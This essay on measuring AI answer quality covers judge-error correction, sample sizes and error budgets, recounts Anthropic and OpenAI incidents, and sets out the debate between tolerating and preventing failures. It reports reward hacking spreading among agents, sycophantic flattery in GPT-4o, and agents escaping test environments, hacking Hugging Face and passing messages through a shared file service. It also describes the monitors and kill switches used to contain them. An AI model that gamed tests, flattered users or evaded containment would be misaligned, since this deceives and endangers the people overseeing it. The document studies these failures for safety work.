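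Many teams therefore use a language model as a judge. Chen and colleagues describe three automatic methods. A model can check its own answer, a second model can learn from human grades, or software can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In their view, none of these is both cheap and fully effective. Comparing answers also misses any mistake the model makes every time.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

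A judge makes two kinds of mistake, so the team needs two measures of its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The team estimates both by having people carefully grade some answers that the judge has also graded.

The answers that pass are a mixture of correct answers and wrong ones that the judge missed:

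- observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

- true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 92% of the answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.72 ÷ 0.75, or 96%. Of 1,000 answers, 960 are correct, and the judge passes 912 of them. It also passes 8 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 920, or 92%. Without the correction, the team would estimate an error rate of 8%, twice the true rate of 4%.

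When most answers are correct, errors in the judge's measured sensitivity affect the corrected estimate far more than errors in its specificity. If the specificity were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the estimate would fall only from 96% to 95.4%. But a sensitivity of 0.93 would raise it to 98.6%, and a sensitivity of 0.97 would lower it to 93.5%. To measure the sensitivity to within two percentage points, the team would need the judge to grade about 460 answers that people had identified as correct. Even then, the team couldn't be sure whether it had met a target of 95%.

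The judge's accuracy can also change when the service does. Suppose a new version writes more persuasively, and the judge now rejects only half of the wrong answers instead of 80%. If the true rate falls from 96% to 94%, then out of 1,000 answers the judge passes 893 of the 940 correct ones and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. The pass rate rises from 92.0% to 92.3% even though the number of wrong answers has risen from 40 to 60. The team therefore has to check the judge against people again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

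### How many answers to grade

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version has reduced the share of correct answers from 80% to 77%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of answers it must grade from each version is approximately:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03²

This comes to about 2,900 answers per version. The first bracket comes from the two risks the team has chosen, the second measures the random variation in the results, and the last term is the fall the team wants to detect. Because the fall is squared, detecting a smaller one takes many more answers, about 25,600 per version for a fall from 80% to 79%.

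These figures are correct only if the judge makes no errors. The judge described above would pass 80% of the old version's answers and 77.75% of the new version's, so the measured difference would shrink from 3 points to 2.25 and the team would need about 5,200 answers per version.

A team comparing two versions of an AI service can save a lot of work by giving both the same questions. Suppose 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. With a perfect judge, about 780 questions are enough to detect the drop. The team can use stored requests for this if it also stored what the tools returned at the time. But it can't learn from stored requests how users react to the new version, such as whether they ask more follow-up questions.

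### Setting a target and responding to a breach

Suppose the team sets an objective of 95% correct fare answers over 28 days and grades 200 answers a day, or 5,600 in total. Sampling error makes the corrected estimate uncertain by about one percentage point either way. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity adds more, so some of the grading money is better spent on checking the judge.

Grading 200 answers a day gives only about eight an hour, too few for the hourly alerts that engineers use for availability. Simple tests on every answer can detect some errors within minutes, such as an invented price, an empty answer or text in the wrong language. The daily sample is still needed to find subtler errors.

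When the estimate falls below 95%, people should first grade some of the answers themselves, because the judge may have changed. They should also check whether users are now asking harder questions. If the service has gotten worse, the team stops all changes except repairs and returns to the last version that met the objective. A company that rents its model can ask the supplier for an earlier version or switch to another model. It may also have to warn users who received wrong answers.

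### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate bugs:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to the load balancing on 29 August made it far more common.
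- **Corrupted text.** A wrong setting on some of the Google chips that run Claude occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious mistakes.
- **Missing tokens.** New code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The most likely token sometimes disappeared from the choices.

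In the worst hour, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). If a user's message went to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the problems went unnoticed inside the company for too long. Anthropic's evaluations missed what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs affected different models on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory. These were gray failures, meaning problems that users notice but monitoring doesn't detect.

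A correctness objective for the whole service would probably have missed the first bug for weeks. Suppose the right servers answer 80% of difficult questions correctly and the wrong ones only 60%. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need nearly a million graded answers from before the bug and as many from after it to detect the drop. With 16% of requests on the wrong servers, they would need about 2,600 from each period. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 80 answers from each, but engineers would have to suspect that the servers might differ and record which one produced each answer.

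Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems.

### Three changes at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's next quality problem was in the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code. The model and its servers were working properly, so evaluating the model on live servers would not have caught the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, each meant to make the product faster or its answers shorter.

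| Change | In effect in 2026 | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, and many complained. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong trade-off. With a correctness objective, someone would have had to state the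 acceptable loss of quality before the release, though the objective would not have determined how much quality to give up for speed.

Anthropic's second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it on every later turn of that session. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Claude kept working but progressively lost track of its reasons. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored results, which probably explains why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

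This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it when engineers tried to reproduce it, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code to review, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A single test on a known bug doesn't show how many other bugs a model would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

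Anthropic describes resumed sessions as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reports having 11 such sessions open and estimates spending more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user may not be typical, but the disagreement is a good reason to sample real traffic, which includes resumed sessions as often as people use them.

The third change added a line to the system prompt instructing Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the line.

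A team that runs many evaluations will find a drop in one of them by chance, but a similar drop in two models is less likely to be chance. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained, or whether 3% means percentage points. If the score fell 3 percentage points from 80%, a small set of tests could easily have missed the drop. Removing the line was reasonable even without certainty, because doing so had little downside.

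Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days, but each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It rejected suggestions that it had not been open with customers, telling Fortune (2026) that its postmortem documented the causes in full. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

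Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to test the effect of each line. Changes that could make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. More Anthropic staff will use the public version. These measures fit the three failures well, but gradual releases help only if the company grades enough answers at each stage. At the first stage of a canary release, a fall of a few points could take days to detect.

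### When users prefer the worse version

Although Anthropic's users were right when its tests were wrong, users' approval contributed to a problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. For an update that it withdrew that month, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that this weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger.

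The update did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, and users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the updated model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it relied on the evaluation and user test results.

Users can easily recognize broken code or an assistant that loses the context of a task, so complaints are good evidence of such faults. They are much less likely to complain about a wrong answer that matches their views. A team can still use ratings to find answers worth checking, but the people who grade those answers should compare them with the facts and not know how users rated them. A team can also ask the model the same question from opposite sides. If the model's answers support both parties to a dispute, at least one is probably flattery.

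### Whether one budget can cover all errors

Error budgets work best when failures do about the same amount of harm, but the harm from wrong answers often varies. Suppose the flight assistant gives 100,000 answers in 28 days, with an objective of 95% correct. Its budget allows 5,000 wrong answers. Most of these might only miss a slightly cheaper fare, but 5,000 tickets for the wrong day would also be within the budget.

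The team could give each error a weight, such as 1 point for a missed fare and 100 for a ticket on the wrong day, and allow 5,000 points in total. A release that prevented 1,000 missed fares would then make room for ten more wrong tickets. This trade is defensible if both errors cost money and the company pays the refunds. It is much harder to defend if the second error instead reveals a passenger's passport number to a stranger, since that passenger gains nothing from other people's cheaper fares.

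Weights also make a sampled estimate very unstable. If the team grades 5,600 of the 100,000 answers, each graded answer represents about 18 answers. One wrong ticket in the sample would therefore count for about 1,800 points, more than a third of the budget. If the sample contained none, the estimate would be zero.

Rare, serious errors need a different kind of measurement. To show with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000, the team would have to grade about 30,000 answers and find no serious errors. At 200 answers a day, that would take 150 days. Instead, the team can have a judging model screen every answer. Suppose ten of the 100,000 answers contain a serious error, and the judge flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the serious errors, along with about 1,000 harmless answers. People would have to read about 36 flagged answers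 a day, which a small team can manage.

A team can therefore reasonably give each task its own correctness budget for similarly severe errors and review every serious error as an incident. This takes more work, since four tasks with the same sample size would need 800 graded answers a day. More measurements also produce more false alarms. The team has to decide in advance which errors are serious, and it may overlook some.

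The developer of a general model has a harder problem, because the same wrong answer can be trivial for one user and dangerous for another. A mistake in converting teaspoons to millilitres might spoil a cake or give a child too much medicine. The developer can measure how often its model gets conversions right, but it often can't see what people use them for. A company that builds a medicine app on the model knows what the conversions are for, so it has to set its own correctness objective, even if the developer publishes one.

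## Whether AI failures should be tolerated or prevented

An error budget, whether for downtime or for wrong answers, makes sense only if the failures it permits are acceptable. They usually are for web search, where a failed search delays someone by a few seconds. Such failures happen often enough to study, show up on a graph within minutes, and end when engineers roll back the release. They rarely affect every user at once, and a refund or an apology is enough to make up for the harm. AI models that companies serve from the cloud meet some of these conditions much better than others.

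### Six conditions for tolerating failure

Failures can be tolerated only if the loss from each one is limited. A chatbot's wrong answer about a film's release date meets this condition. An agent's permissions determine how much it can lose. An agent that can spend $500 can lose $500, while one that holds the key to a company's only database could ruin the company. The model's developer often doesn't know which permissions its customers will grant.

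Failures also have to be frequent enough for engineers to learn from them. AI services make plenty of ordinary mistakes, and even serious incidents may no longer be rare. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But developers replace their models often, and a lesson about one model may not hold for the next. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add in their USENIX article that learning from failures doesn't necessarily help engineers anticipate something that has never happened. Google also works hard to prevent failures, which leaves its engineers with less data to learn from.

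Engineers can easily detect a failed server and recover quickly, but a drop in a model's answer quality is harder to detect and fix. One such drop at Anthropic in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks. Rolling back a model also doesn't restore what an agent has deleted.

Failures shouldn't all happen at once. Suppose 10,000 accountants each have one client and a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. If they err independently, about 100 clients file wrong returns, give or take 10. If all 10,000 clients instead use one model with the same 1% chance of error, usually nobody files a wrong return, but for one rule in 100 everybody does. The average number of wrong returns is the same. The model's mistake may be easier to correct, because someone only has to find it once. Shared errors do more damage when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance if 10,000 people take the same bad medical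 advice and need hospital beds in the same week. Real models fall between these extremes, since their answers vary with the wording of the question.

Finally, the company has to be able to compensate the people it harms. It can refund a wrong ticket, but it can't compensate someone who has died, and some losses would exceed the value of everything it owns. Bystanders, to whom Perrow gave particular weight, may not know which company to ask for compensation.

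An assistant that answers casual questions meets most of these conditions. An agent with broad access to live systems may fail most of them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the faulty test and returns the answer it expects. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

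When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

When agents copy accepted cheats, a system that relies on several agents can cause harm far more often. Suppose three agents handle a task in turn, and harm follows only if all three cheat. If each cheated independently 4% of the time, harm would follow about once in 16,000 tasks. If the second and third agents instead copy an accepted cheat 94% of the time, harm follows about once in 28 tasks (0.04 × 0.94 × 0.94).

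Shared instructions had a similar effect. In the teams' first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

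Catching cheating did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

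Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Whether agents copy a cheat also depends on the model. Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model, used only programming tasks, and usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes an informal check in which an engineer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, so the rate in that project is below about 1.5% at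 95% confidence. No run removed the cheat either, so it would have stayed for other agents to find.

In a less artificial case, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a flaw in the grading software, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Overall, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid notes that the agents who reported it had no way to stop it. A company that relies on its agents to check one another therefore has to measure how often they fail together. Mixing models from different developers might help, but that also needs testing.

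### The case for tolerance

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument for tolerating failure in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Wildavsky objected to demands that people prove a technology safe before trying it. Nobody can prove this without some trial, so the demand blocks new technologies, including ones that would have made people safer. Anticipation also uses resources on predicted dangers that may never arrive, which leaves less for the dangers nobody predicted. He still favored anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent.

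The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think it is too hard to identify AI's risks before deployment, and that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better, although it is often unclear what caused the harm. So they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage, much as engineers rehearse a restore. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more effort into email filters than into teaching models to refuse.

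OpenAI has made a related argument for releasing its models gradually. In a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence, it wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from experience while the stakes are lower. OpenAI (2025) still named "iterative deployment" among the foundations of its safety framework. In July 2026, for example, the company ran a test that was possible only because of earlier failures. It replayed cases from internal use in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new monitors running. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

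A cloud provider can also change or stop a model for all its users at once. OpenAI says its public services are centralized and that it can already take them offline, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). This is an advantage over software that runs on customers' own machines. But central control also means that a fault reaches everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this kind of concentration and worry, for instance, about an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. With many providers, each fault reaches fewer people, but nobody can switch all the models off. Stopping a model is also safe only while nobody depends on it. An emergency stop would cause harm if hospitals, for example, had come to rely on the model.

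### The case for prevention

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that learning from failure stops working once an AI system is capable enough. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods have to work on the first system that could. If the methods fail then, no one will survive to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers mostly can't repair after launch. They want governments to halt the development of such systems worldwide.

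A good safety record would be weak evidence that this danger is small. If developers released 50 powerful models without a catastrophe, the risk per model could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), and the next model would probably be more capable than those 50. Even a 1% risk per model would mean a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 releases (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 1% because they think nobody has a sound basis for such estimates, and they are right that it is invented. The 6% requires no such estimate, because it is only the highest risk consistent with 50 safe releases.

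Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. Their main reason is that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

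This reply is weaker against a system that behaves well because it recognizes a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals and using other AI to detect deception. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these methods will keep up. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. The essay nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because defenders need to keep pace with their adversaries.

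Prevention can create dangers too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organizations would be nearly impossible to enforce and would produce single points of failure. They also admit that spreading AI widely through open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore advise governments to proceed cautiously with such measures and be ready to change course.

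Much of the dispute is about whether small failures will precede large ones and whether developers will act on them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the models had used an internal file service as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The incident supports tolerance because OpenAI survived, investigated and changed its controls. But it counts against the idea that developers can safely gain experience in low-stakes settings, because an internal test was supposed to be one.

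Tolerating failure seems right for ordinary wrong answers from AI, since nobody could anticipate them all and most do little harm. Tolerance is much harder to defend when failures could happen all at once and do unlimited, permanent damage. It works because people learn from failures, which they can do only if the first failure leaves them able to act.

### What more cautious industries do

Google writes in its SRE book that it can use error budgets to make changes faster because most of its software doesn't put lives directly at risk, unlike software in nuclear power, aviation or medicine. The book's account of other industries relies on what a dozen employees remembered of earlier jobs, so it is better evidence of what those industries do than of how well their practices work.

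Some practices from nuclear operations are directly relevant to AI agents. The US nuclear Navy avoided automation partly because a computer could make a large, irreparable mistake too quickly. Operating a valve took an operator, a supervisor and a third crew member on the phone to the engineering watch officer. British nuclear plants, by contrast, had a rule of thumb to automate any response needed within 30 minutes. The two practices are compatible if people approve dangerous actions and machines stop them.

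At one trading company, a team separate from the traders watched for trouble. Its first response to anything abnormal was to shut the system down, and only that team could start it again, however much money the traders thought they were missing out on.

### What OpenAI prevents and what it tolerates

OpenAI now uses both approaches. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public.

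| What OpenAI does | Prevents or tolerates failure |
|---|---|
| Trains its most capable models without live internet access | Prevents |
| Requires a safety review before each wider release | Prevents |
| Surrounds research models with several barriers | Both, since each barrier prevents escapes but the extra ones are there in case it fails |
| Monitors everything these models do during research | Tolerates |
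| Can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Tolerates |
| Lets employees use a model before the public does | Tolerates, by letting failures happen among fewer users |

An incident on 20 September showed why stopping a model quickly matters. An agent in training exploited a badly configured internet directory service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. Under the British nuclear rule, that response should have been automatic. OpenAI's system now automatically pauses the work when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

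OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system with the 35-second limit. Each time a research job requests more output from a model, software checks whether the job still has permission to run. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room itself breaks down, output stops, so the system fails closed. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary halt wastes only time and money.

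An agent deleting 466 files a second, as Claude Code allegedly did in one case, would still delete about 16,000 in 35 seconds. And the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the halt. If detection takes 15 minutes, as it may have in September, a faster halt will make little difference. Better detection takes more compute, however, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

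OpenAI has also accepted delays to prevent failures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. After the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic initially argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its own safeguards held.

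Prevention requires deciding beforehand what is safe enough. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* did this with capability thresholds. OpenAI would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and "Critical" capability required safeguards even during development. By August 2026 the company considered these rules outdated and was rewriting them, which fits Wildavsky's doubts about anticipation.

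The company now wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how risky a system is. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. A safety case for one model may therefore provide little evidence about the risks of its successor.

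Someone also needs the authority to say no. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could approve or reject them, and a board committee oversaw the leaders' decisions. The trading company gave its enforcement team more power, since the traders could not overrule it.
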